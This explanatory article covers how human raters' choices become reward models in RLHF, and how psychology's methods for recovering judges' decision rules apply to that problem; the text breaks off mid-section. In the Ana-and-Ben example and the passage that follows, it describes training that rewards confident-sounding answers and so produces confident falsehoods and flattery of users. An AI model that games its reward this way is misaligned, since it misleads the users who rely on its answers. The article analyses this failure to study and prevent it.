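# Recovering human raters' decision rules for reward modelling, and when a recovered rule is the right target

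## From human comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and mostly for qualities that people can recognise but cannot put into a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear. Human raters compare two or more outputs and mark which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred outputs higher scores. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

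One rater checks the facts and another goes by tone, but the training data usually record only which output each rater chose. Psychologists have worked since 1960 on recovering people's ways of deciding from their judgments. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, now face the same problem, because a system trained on the judgments may adopt the raters' ways of deciding, including their flaws.

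### The training pipeline

A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This pre-training gives it most of its abilities, but also a tendency to reproduce whatever the text contained, harmful passages among the rest. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides what comes next into four steps:

1. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, for instance how harmful they are.
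2. Where more than one rater has judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, perhaps by majority.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the rankings, so that it can score any output, including ones no rater has seen.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in March 2022. Its developers first trained the model to imitate answers written by people, then used comparisons and reinforcement learning (Lambert and Timbers, 2026, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*). A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and depends just as much on raters' choices.

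The comparisons carry limited information. In some early work, including Anthropic's on its Claude models, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that developers then discarded the strength of the preference and kept only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The chosen answer is only the one the rater preferred, and sometimes both are wrong. Developers accept this because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one.

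### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small addition. An extra layer takes the model's internal state at the end of an answer and converts it into one number, the score. To fit that number to raters' choices, the developer needs an assumption about how scores and choices relate, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

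P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The model's probability that a rater chooses one answer over another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 1 / 1.45 ≈ 0.69. The model therefore predicts that raters would choose A about 69 times in 100.

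Fitting works backwards, from choices to scores. For each comparison the developer computes a loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what the rater did:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss in the example is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, if the rater picked A, and −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. Each comparison pushes on the gap between the two scores with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, so a choice of A widens the gap with a strength of 0.31 and a choice of B narrows it with a strength of 0.69. If raters choose A 69% of the time, the pushes cancel out and the gap stays at 0.8.

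The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores. As Lambert notes, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and loss as any other pair with the same gap, so a score on its own does not show whether an answer is good or bad.

The formula can also be read as a theory of the rater. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, presents it as a model of someone "noisily rational", who has a true reward in mind for each option and usually picks the option with the higher one. A parameter β, which multiplies both scores, sets how reliable the person is. The probability of choosing A over B is 0.5 when β is 0, the 0.69 above when β is 1, and about 0.98 when β is 5. Freedman grants that the model misses some of the nuances of human decision-making, but credits it with realistically predicting that people make more mistakes when the options are close.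 The model does not describe what a rater reads or looks up before choosing.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to RLHF. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. With rubrics, an AI judge checks the output against a list of written criteria and combines the results into a score. According to Lambert and Timbers, automatic checking has become central to many training recipes since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product head at Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, said that more than half of the firm's training work involved reinforcement learning on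 tasks, up from probably less than a quarter six months before.

Many outputs cannot be checked this way, and for those *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. The comparisons need not come from people. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a language model picks the better of two answers using a principle from a written list. Lambert estimates that an AI comparison costs less than a cent and a human one costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data are consistent but biased in ways that can carry over into the trained model. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows the mix of human and AI comparisons behind the latest models.

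There is good evidence that AI companies still use human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers, alongside training toward a written constitution. OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors for Project Lily, which Cox (2026) described in September from leaked documents in *Inside 'Project Lily'*. The contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and rate and criticise several ChatGPT replies. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, they give each of four replies a mark from 1 to 7 and justify their choice in writing.

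Rubrics also rely on human judgment. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reported that the data company Mercor employs doctors, lawyers and other specialists who grade answers against criteria they wrote after consulting colleagues. Such a rubric is an expert's attempt to set down in advance how to judge an answer. The expert might judge differently without the rubric, but discussing that possibility requires more exact terms.

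### What a decision rule is

A decision rule is the procedure a rater uses to turn what they see of the options into a judgment. "Count the factual errors and take the answer with fewer" is a decision rule, and so is "take the longer one". Careless or deliberately bad procedures also count. In remarks to the news site 404 Media, reported in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, one contractor admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst output on purpose. The Bradley-Terry loss gives a choice made that way the same weight as a careful one.

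An outcome preference contains much less information, because it includes only which option the rater chose, not how they chose it. The loss uses only this preference, such as "A over B".

A reward function assigns a number to every output. It can reproduce the choices that a rule leads to without containing any of the rule's steps, and for some rules no such function exists. Suppose a rater takes the more accurate answer when the two differ by at least two errors, and otherwise takes the shorter. Give this rater three answers:

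| Answer | Errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 300 |
| B | 1 | 200 |
| C | 2 | 100 |

The rater prefers B to A and C to B, because each is shorter and has only one more error. But the rater prefers A to C, because the difference in errors is large enough to count. These preferences are circular, so no set of three scores can represent them, even though the rater follows a definite rule. Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the field has treated rewards and preferences as interchangeable when they are different kinds of thing, and gives circular preferences as one reason why a single score may fail to represent what people want.

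Values, the things a person cares about, are different again, and a decision rule can serve them badly. A rater who cares a lot about accuracy but has two minutes and no knowledge of the subject may pick whichever answer sounds more expert. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 1973 that, in general, what people choose is not the same as what they prefer, and Lambert counts this among the difficulties that RLHF inherited from economics.

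Developers use written instructions to tell raters what to do. One of OpenAI's guides for Project Lily, which Cox quotes, calls for responses that understand the user's intent, help accurately, and come in a clear and "appropriately warm" style. A rater still has to decide how much warmth makes up for a vague answer. A reviewer also complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Even the wording of a single question can change the task. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" is being asked to reproduce the company's view, while a rater asked whether most people would find an output offensive has to guess what other people think. Coyne connects such wordings to the different roles a rater can have, as the designers' stand-in, a source of evidence or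 an authority in their own right. Companies publish little about their instructions or their raters' choices, so outsiders can seldom check how closely the choices follow the instructions.

### Two raters who agree

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. Answer A is "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is so low." Answer B is "I'm not certain, but I think it's 100 °C, the same as anywhere." Two raters, Ana and Ben, both choose A. Ana chose it because she looked up the answer and found that A is correct. Ben doesn't know the answer and chose A because it sounds confident. They have the same outcome preference, and their entries in the training data are identical.

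With the tones swapped, one answer states confidently that water always boils at 100 °C, and the other hesitantly suggests that it boils nearer 70 °C up there. Ana chooses the hesitant answer and Ben chooses the confident one.

Suppose a reward model's score gives a response *a* points for being correct and *b* points for sounding confident. If every comparison in the training data resembles the first pair, then *a* = 0.8 with *b* = 0 (Ana's version) fits exactly as well as *a* = 0 with *b* = 0.8 (Ben's version). Both produce a score gap of 0.8, a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. On the swapped pair, Ana's version gives the correct answer a probability of 0.69, while Ben's gives it 0.31.

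This matters because the last step of the pipeline produces new answers and reinforces whichever score well. It would hardly matter if the reward model only ranked answers like those in its training data. If confident answers score higher, the language model can raise its score on every question by dropping its hedges, including on questions where it is wrong. Becoming correct more often is harder. Training therefore tends to produce many answers that are confident and false. Ana and Ben disagree on such answers, and the original comparisons gave no guidance on them. Ben would still approve of them, and a user who relied on them would be worse off than before.

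Ana and Ben are invented, but people who build reward models worry about the same mechanism. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) observe that a rater weighs correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the model receives one signal with no breakdown. They say the model may therefore learn surface patterns, such as favouring longer or more polite responses. According to Lambert, other biases that can pass from preference data into a finished model include flattery of the user, formatting habits and an outsized influence of an answer's opening words.

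### Predicting, following and training toward a rule

Predictive fit is how often a recovered rule gives the same answer as the rater, ideally on comparisons that weren't used to find the rule. A rule can fit well even if the rater doesn't use it. Suppose Ana always picks the correct answer and pays no attention to tone. If the correct answer is also the more confident one in 90 out of 100 pairs, the rule "take the more confident answer" will match her choices in those 90 pairs.

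Process fidelity is how closely the rule follows the steps Ana takes to reach her answers, beyond matching the answers themselves. To establish it, the researcher needs more than a high rate of agreement. Further evidence might come from the ten pairs in which correctness and confidence point to different answers, a record of what Ana looked up, or her own account of her reasons, if it can be trusted. This assumes that Ana has a rule stable enough to find, which is somewhat doubtful because real raters are inconsistent.

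Whether anyone should train a system toward a recovered rule depends on the overseer, the person or body whose judgment the training is meant to serve. The overseer may be the rater but may equally be a company or a public, so data about Ana or Ben cannot settle the question alone. Even if a researcher recovered Ben's rule perfectly, including its steps, an overseer who wants true answers should still refuse to use it. A recovered rule is a faithful target only if it matches how the rater judges, holds beyond the cases it was fitted on, and is one the overseer would endorse. Ana's rule would probably qualify for questions about boiling points, but it would be of little use for choosing between two poems, where there is nothing to look up.

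## Recovering a rater's weights by regression

The oldest way to recover a rule such as Ana's is to treat her judgment as a weighted sum of cues, which are the features of an answer that she could use. If she judges roughly this way, a statistical fit to enough of her judgments will reveal the weights. Psychologists call this method policy capturing. They developed it by studying clinicians, loan officers and admissions committees, and they call anyone who gives the judgments a "judge", whatever their job.

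### From judgments to weights

Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe a study that shows the usual design. In 2001 Dhami and Ayton examined how 81 British court judges decided on bail. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Fix the cues. Dhami and Ayton read the research and the legal guidelines, interviewed judges and watched bail hearings. They settled on nine cues, among them the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's ties to the community.
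2. Collect many judgments from each person. Every judge received the same 41 invented cases by post and decided whether to grant bail, grant it with conditions or keep the defendant in custody.
3. Build in some checks. Seven of the cases were duplicates, to measure test-retest reliability, and seven more were for testing the finished model.
4. Regress each person's judgments on the cues, one person at a time.
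5. Read the weights, which describe how far and in which direction each cue moved that person's judgments.

The regression in step 4 normally has the form

judgment = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + error

where the x's are the cue values in a case and the b's are the weights. The fit picks the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. The multiple correlation, R, is the correlation between the equation's predictions and the judgments themselves, and R² is the share of the variation in the judgments that the equation accounts for.

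Regression requires every case to have the same list of cues, expressed as numbers or ordered categories. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, accepted that this excludes things a clinician might notice in an interview. He thought the loss unavoidable, because nobody can work out how a judge combined the information without knowing what the information was. A chatbot's answer comes with no such list, so a researcher has to choose the cues, such as errors, length and hedging, and score every answer on them. If the researcher scores confidence but not correctness, and the two usually go together, a regression on Ana's choices will give confidence a large weight that belongs to correctness.

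The Bradley-Terry model also works for raters who choose between two answers, if the score r is a weighted sum of cues. The difference between two scores then depends only on the differences between the answers' cues, so a logistic regression of the choices on those differences recovers the weights. Suppose a rater's fitted weights are −0.9 for each factual error and +0.2 for each extra hundred words. An answer with one fewer error and a hundred fewer words than its rival scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 higher, so it has a predicted 67% chance of being chosen. For this rater, one error cancels out 450 extra words, a trade-off that a single choice would not show.

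### Hoffman's relative weights

The size of a raw weight depends on the units of its cue, so researchers usually standardise the cues and judgments first. A standardised weight, or beta, is the number of standard deviations the predicted judgment changes when one cue increases by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. Hoffman raised three objections to using betas to describe a judge. Betas are hard to compare between judges whose equations fit unequally well. When cues are correlated, the squared betas don't add up to the variation that the equation predicts. And a beta doesn't isolate its own cue's contribution.

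He proposed a relative weight instead:

w = β × r / R²

Here β is the cue's beta, r is the plain correlation between the cue and the judgment, and R² is the squared multiple correlation. A judge's relative weights sum to 1, so one can read them as shares of the predictable part of the judgments.

Hoffman uses an example from a statistics textbook in which two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. The judgment correlates 0.40 with the first cue and not at all with the second. Regression still gives betas of 0.80 and −0.566, as if the judge counted the second cue heavily against a case. The second beta is negative because subtracting the second cue removes a part of the first that is unrelated to the judgment. Hoffman pointed out that this beta would be the same even if the judge had never seen the second cue. R² is 0.32, so the relative weights are 0.80 × 0.40 / 0.32 = 1 for the first cue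 and −0.566 × 0 / 0.32 = 0 for the second.

He also considered the opposite worry, that a cue the judge ignores could get weight because it correlates with one the judge uses. If someone estimates intelligence from school grades alone, the estimates will correlate with the father's IQ, because grades correlate with it. But if the equation also includes grades, the father's IQ gets a beta of zero and therefore a relative weight of zero.

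However, relative weights can be negative, which makes no sense for a share. If the judgment in the two-cue example correlated 0.10 with the second cue instead of zero, the weights would be about 1.16 and −0.16. This happens only when cues are correlated. An experimenter who invents the cases can make the cues uncorrelated, but some cases will then look odd, and the judge may treat them differently from real ones. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should draw cases from the situations to which they want to generalise, but Dhami and Mumpower report that few have done so.

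Researchers tend to find short rules whichever weights they use. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the fitted equations contain about three cues on average, and most people do not use all the available cues. The exact weights also matter less than one might expect, since the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that equal weights often predict well.

### What the weights leave out

If an equation fits a judge's ratings imperfectly, it may omit part of the judge's rule, or the judge may have been inconsistent. Hoffman distinguished these explanations by having his judges repeat the task. Judges 15 and 18 estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine-cue profiles, then did so again several days later.

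| | Judge 15 | Judge 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the equation (R) | 0.948 | 0.829 |
| Test-retest reliability | 0.876 | 0.836 |
| Fit after correcting for unreliability | above 1.00 | 0.907 |
| Fit on profiles not used for fitting | 0.937 | 0.837 |

No equation can predict the random part of a judgment, which changes when the same person sees the same profile again, so the standard correction divides R by the square root of the reliability. For Judge 18 that is 0.829 / √0.836 = 0.907. Squaring 0.907 gives 0.823, so the weighted sum missed 17.7% of the consistent variance in this judge's estimates. For Judge 15 the same division gives about 1.01. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but R and the reliability are both estimates, and either may be slightly off. The weighted sum probably captured all the consistent variance in Judge 15's estimates.

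The equation accounts for about 69% of the variation in Judge 18's estimates, and inconsistency for about 16%. The remaining 15% comes from something stable that isn't a weighted sum, perhaps a threshold or a cue whose meaning depends on another cue. Such patterns are hard to pin down. Hoffman modelled a psychologist's ratings of people's sociability using products of cues and extra emphasis on extreme scores, because the psychologist had described judging that way. This model fitted slightly worse than the plain weighted sum, at 0.88 against 0.91.

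Hoffman called his equations "paramorphic" because they can predict a judge's ratings well without reproducing the judge's mental process. He also asked his judges how much each cue counted, and Judge 18's answers were closer to the fitted weights than Judge 15's.

### The lens model

Hoffman's equations describe a judge but do not show whether the judge is accurate. That requires a second equation, which predicts the truth from the same cues. The idea comes from Brunswik, who studied perception and thought people see the world through imperfect, overlapping cues, much as light reaches the eye through a lens. His former student Kenneth Hammond applied this lens model to clinical judgment in 1955. In one of Hammond's examples, ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. Equations fitted to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients predicted the judgments of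 the other 39 with a median correlation of 0.85.

In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues expressed the relation between the two equations as a formula, which Tucker simplified the same year:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The left-hand side, rₐ, is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the judgments and the truth. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) uses the formula to reanalyse a study in which 29 clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The truth was a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis.

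| Term | Meaning | Average for the 29 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| G | How well the judge's weights match the best weights: the correlation between the two equations' predictions | 0.68 |
| Rₑ | How predictable the truth is from a weighted sum of the cues | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | How predictable the judge is from a weighted sum of the cues | 0.77 |
| C | Whether what is left over in the judgments matches what is left over in the truth | 0.08 |

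The first term of the formula is the accuracy the judge gets from weighing cues: 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.241. The second term is the accuracy the judge gets from anything a weighted sum doesn't capture, such as an informative combination of scores: 0.08 × 0.888 × 0.638 = 0.045. They add up to 0.286. Goldberg reports an average accuracy of 0.28, which differs slightly because applying the formula to averages need not give exactly the average result.

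Some researchers call Rₛ consistency, but as Judge 18 showed, it can fall below 1 either because the rater is inconsistent or because the rater's rule isn't a weighted sum. For example, a rater who always takes the more accurate answer unless it is over 300 words long might give the same response every time and still have a low Rₛ. Dhami and Mumpower note that Hammond came to use "cognitive control" for a rater's agreement with their own equation, and "consistency" only for agreement with their own earlier judgments.

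### How a model can beat the person it copies

Suppose the clinic replaces the psychologist with the psychologist's equation. The equation applies its weights with perfect consistency, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second half of the formula becomes zero, leaving G × Rₑ, or 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The equation is a little more accurate than the person, although it was built only from that person's judgments, without using the patients' diagnoses.

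This is called bootstrapping, a name it shares with an unrelated statistical technique. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes it as translating an expert's rules into a model by regressing the expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. The explanation for the gain is that judges get tired, bored and distracted. Their judgments wobble around their own policy, and random wobble can only lower accuracy. The equation keeps the policy and drops the wobble. It also drops whatever the judge knew that doesn't fit a weighted sum, so the gain is a balance of two amounts:

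gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

For Goldberg's average clinician, using the weights more consistently adds 0.072 and losing knowledge subtracts 0.045, for a net gain of about 0.03.

The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 clinicians were less accurate than the equations fitted to their judgments, and none of the other four was much more accurate. Because Goldberg had fitted and tested the equations on the same patients, he repeated the comparison with equations fitted to some of the patients and tested on the rest. The equations were still more accurate in 86% of comparisons when fitted to half the patients, and in 72% when fitted to only a tenth (86 patients).

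Goldberg also recounts a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, whose subjects learned to judge figures by size, shape and colour. The experimenters made the correct answers depend on combinations of the three. One subject reached an accuracy of 0.84, and a weighted sum fitted to that subject's answers reached 0.89. The weighted sum did better even though it could not represent the combinations, evidently because the subject's inconsistency lowered accuracy more than leaving out the combinations did.

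Bootstrapping fails when the equation loses more by leaving out what the judge picks up beyond the weighted sum than it gains by applying the judge's weights consistently. Goldberg's patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and in one group of 181 the clinicians averaged 0.20 while their equations averaged only 0.13. The clinicians' weights suited that group badly (G was 0.24), so applying them consistently added only about 0.03, while leaving out what the clinicians picked up beyond the weighted sum lost about 0.10. Bootstrapping also gains little when the judge already behaves almost exactly like an equation. Too little data can also make the weights unreliable. When Goldberg fitted 11 weights to 33 patients, the equation beat the clinician only 62% of the time.

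A more serious limit is that an equation reproduces the judge's mistaken beliefs. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too. Bootstrapping raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.31, but the best possible weights for the 11 MMPI scores would have reached 0.46. The remaining gap comes mainly from poorly chosen weights, which bootstrapping preserves. If the weights point the wrong way, so that G is negative, applying them more consistently makes the results worse.

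### Averaging the judges

Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. These averages had an accuracy of 0.35, higher than that of either the typical clinician or the typical clinician's equation. An equation fitted to the averages reached only 0.33.

The same formula explains why. Random errors differ from one clinician to the next, so averaging cancels most of them, and Rₛ rises from 0.77 to 0.89. That leaves much less random error for an equation to remove. With a G of 0.72, removing it gains 0.72 × 0.46 × 0.11 = 0.036. Averaging preserves the useful knowledge that the clinicians share, and C rises from 0.08 to 0.13. The equation discards that knowledge and so loses about 0.053, for a net loss of roughly 0.017.

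Averaging judges' ratings and modelling them both reduce error, so modelling adds little once the ratings have been averaged. Averaging takes more work, because every judge has to see every case. Goldberg suggested that an equation might still improve on the average of only a handful of judges, whose errors cancel less completely, but he had no firm evidence for this. Averaging also has a drawback for recovering a rater's rule, because the composite's weights blend 29 judges' policies and need not describe any one judge.

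### What the meta-analyses found

Goldberg's result comes from one task. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the lens model equation with results from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". Later, larger reviews mostly support the conclusion that bootstrapping helps, but only slightly.

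Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. (The 2008 journal version has 249 environments.) The judges' mean accuracy was 0.55, and that of their equations, calculated as G × Rₑ, was 0.64. The judges chose weights better than Goldberg's clinicians did, with a mean G of 0.81, and applied them about as steadily, with a mean Rₛ of 0.80.

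The average gain of 0.09 conceals large differences:

| Kind of task or judge | Mean gain from bootstrapping |
|---|---|
| Novices | 0.11 |
| Experts | 0.01 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.10 |
| Field studies | 0.06 |
| Researcher supplies the cue values | 0.10 |
| Judge has to work out the cue values | 0.05 |

Replacing raters with a weighted sum fitted to their own ratings helps least when the raters are experts, probably because they know more that a weighted sum can't express. Experts' mean C was 0.17, against 0.03 for novices. Working out the cue values also takes skill, and an equation can't replace that skill if someone has to supply the values. In reward modelling, raters read whole answers instead of lists of scores, and companies increasingly hire doctors and lawyers as raters. Both findings therefore suggest that a weighted sum fitted to these raters would improve on them less than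 one fitted to students in a laboratory.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Karelaia and Hogarth estimated the equations' accuracy without trying them on new cases, though they say only new cases can really test it. They also suspect that laboratory studies favour the equations because many of those tasks left no room for nonlinear knowledge.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excludes every study in which judges received feedback or could learn as they went, on the grounds that people rarely get such help in real life. Across the remaining 52 tasks, the mean gain was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. Novices again gained more than experts, at 0.12 against 0.03, and the interval for experts included zero. The paper reports gains in 42 of the 52 tasks, but its task-by-task results show 35 gains, 6 zeros and 11 losses. Four of the zeros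 come from a study of weather forecasting, the only one in which experts and novices did the same tasks. Some of the largest losses come from people estimating IQ from inkblot tests.

Neither of these averages is corrected for measurement error. Random error in the judgments or in the record of the truth makes the raw correlation between them understate the real relationship. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, corrected for this in 31 studies, much as Hoffman corrected R. Many of the studies hadn't measured reliability, so the meta-analysis used typical values from elsewhere, such as 0.73 for medical judgments.

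| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Equations' accuracy | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Gain as the authors report it | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The corrected gain of 0.23 is the difference between the corrected equations (0.62) and the *uncorrected* judges (0.39). Correcting both gives a gain of 0.17, but that figure is also hard to interpret. Correcting the judges' accuracy for their own unreliability treats them as more consistent than they are, which makes the gain look too small. Correcting G for the same unreliability raises the gain, probably by too much. G compares the predictions of two equations, and fitting an equation to many judgments already removes most of the random error in them, so the correction risks counting the same improvement twice. In medicine, the reported gain rises from 0.01 to 0.36, which reflects the correction more than the doctors' judgments.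 Measurement error may well hide part of the benefit of bootstrapping, but the uncorrected range of 0.07 to 0.09 is the safer estimate.

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with a truth to check against, such as a diagnosis, a share price or tomorrow's temperature. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only four tasks in which the standard was another person's opinion. The mean gain in those was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, too wide to support any conclusion. Much of what raters of AI outputs judge, such as whether a reply is warm enough, is closer to those four tasks than to a weather forecast. Camerer argued that bootstrapping is most useful where the truth is missing or vague, and that people can apply it there "blindly". That is reasonable if the judges' weights point broadly in the right direction, but nobody can check this by calculating G without a truth to compare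 them with. An equation fitted to Ben's choices would favour the confident answer every time, even when he had wavered and happened to pick the correct one.

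## Recovering thresholds, tallies and other shortcuts

A weighted sum counts every extra unit of a cue the same, regardless of how much of the cue is already present or the values of the other cues. Many people don't judge that way. In interviews about who should get a donated kidney, for example, some people cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Psychologists call this kind of strategy a heuristic, which leaves out some of the information to make a decision quicker, easier or sometimes more accurate. Heuristics may explain part of the 15% of the variation in Judge 18's judgments that was stable but didn't fit Hoffman's equation.

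### The main shortcuts

| Shortcut | Example from rating chatbot answers |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Any answer over 300 words is too long, whether it has 310 words or 900 |
| Ignored cue | Formatting never counts |
| Diminishing returns | A second source adds less than the first, and a tenth adds almost nothing |
| Tallying | Take the answer that is better on more cues, by whatever margin |
| Most prominent cue | Take the answer with fewer errors, and look at length only if the errors are equal |
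| Context-dependent cue | Warmth counts only if the user sounds upset |

In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) wrote two of these shortcuts, tallying and take-the-best, as short programs, which makes them exact. Someone who tallies compares the options on each cue, gives a point to the higher one and none for a tie, and picks the option with more points. Someone who uses take-the-best goes through the cues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one on which the options differ. The size of a difference doesn't matter under either rule. Suppose three experts rate one product (9, 2, 2) and another (4, 3, 3). Tallying favours the second product, by two cues to one. Take-the-best favours the first product if the first expert is the most reliable, and so does an equally weighted sum, by 13 to 10.

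A weighted sum can reproduce some shortcuts. An ignored cue gets a weight of zero. If every cue is yes-or-no, tallying is a weighted sum with equal weights, and take-the-best is one with very steep weights. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) reports a formula that covers both tallying and take-the-best. It came from AutoCog, a system of language-model agents that propose theories of how people choose, test them on online participants and revise whichever does worse. The formula raises each cue's reliability to some power and uses the result as the weight. With reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a power of 0 gives four equal weights. A power of 10 gives about 0.349, 0.107, 0.028 and 0.006. Each of these is larger than the sum of all the later ones, so the most reliable cue that differs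 between the options always decides.

The difficulty starts with graded cues, such as length or the number of errors, and with cues that matter only in some contexts.

### Extreme scores in Meehl's data

Early searches for nonlinear rules in clinicians' judgments had little success. Ganzach (1995), in *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, blamed a lack of good nonlinear models and tried some new ones on the clinicians' ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected in the 1950s and Goldberg had analysed. The new models fitted the ratings better than a weighted sum did.

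They rely on "scatter", which measures how far a patient's scores on a group of related scales spread around their own mean, m:

scatter = √( Σ (xₖ − m)² )

Suppose one patient scores 70 and 70 on two scales associated with psychosis, and another scores 90 and 50. An equally weighted sum gives both patients 140, but the scatter around their mean of 70 is 0 for the first and √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28 for the second. Clinicians tended to rate patients with more scatter on these scales as more psychotic, as if the highest score counted extra. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, points out that this was sensible because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis under the diagnostic system of the time. Across clinicians, the weight given to this scatter had a correlation of 0.57 with C, the term in the lens model formula for the accuracy that a weighted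 sum misses.

Adding scatter to the best linear formula for predicting the diagnosis itself gave Ganzach only a small gain, raising the correlation from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. The clinicians also combined psychotic with neurotic scales in a nonlinear way that had no counterpart in the diagnoses, so a model that describes raters more accurately can also reproduce more of their mistakes.

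Ganzach had to think of scatter before testing it. Hoffman had made a similar guess about how one psychologist used extreme scores, and his equation fitted worse than the plain sum. Learning the shape of each cue's effect from the choices would be better.

### A two-stage model of the rater

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a way to do this. They assume that a rater decides in two stages. The rater first edits each feature of each option, perhaps by ignoring it or by asking only whether it passes a threshold. The rater then compares the edited options. In its main form the model is

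H(x₁, x₂) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(x₁ᵢ) − hᵢ(x₂ᵢ)] )

H is the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2, and x₁ᵢ is the value of feature i in option 1. The editing rule hᵢ turns that value into points. The function σ turns the difference in points into a probability, as the logistic function does in the Bradley-Terry model. Each hᵢ can be nonlinear. If every hᵢ is a straight line, hᵢ(x) = wᵢx, the formula is the logistic regression from the previous section.

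Suppose a rater gives a patient 0 points for having no dependents and 1 point for having any. One, two and three decades of life gained from a transplant earn 0, 0.6 and 0.8 points. A patient with two dependents and one decade to gain gets 1.0 point, and a patient with no dependents and three decades to gain gets 0.8. The rater chooses the first patient with probability σ(0.2), or about 0.55 if σ is logistic. That probability would be the same if the first patient had only one dependent, so a score that is linear in the number of dependents can't reproduce the rater's rule.

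### What the five axioms add

Cousins and colleagues derive the formula from five axioms, properties they think reasonable choices should have. Each axiom narrows the form H can take.

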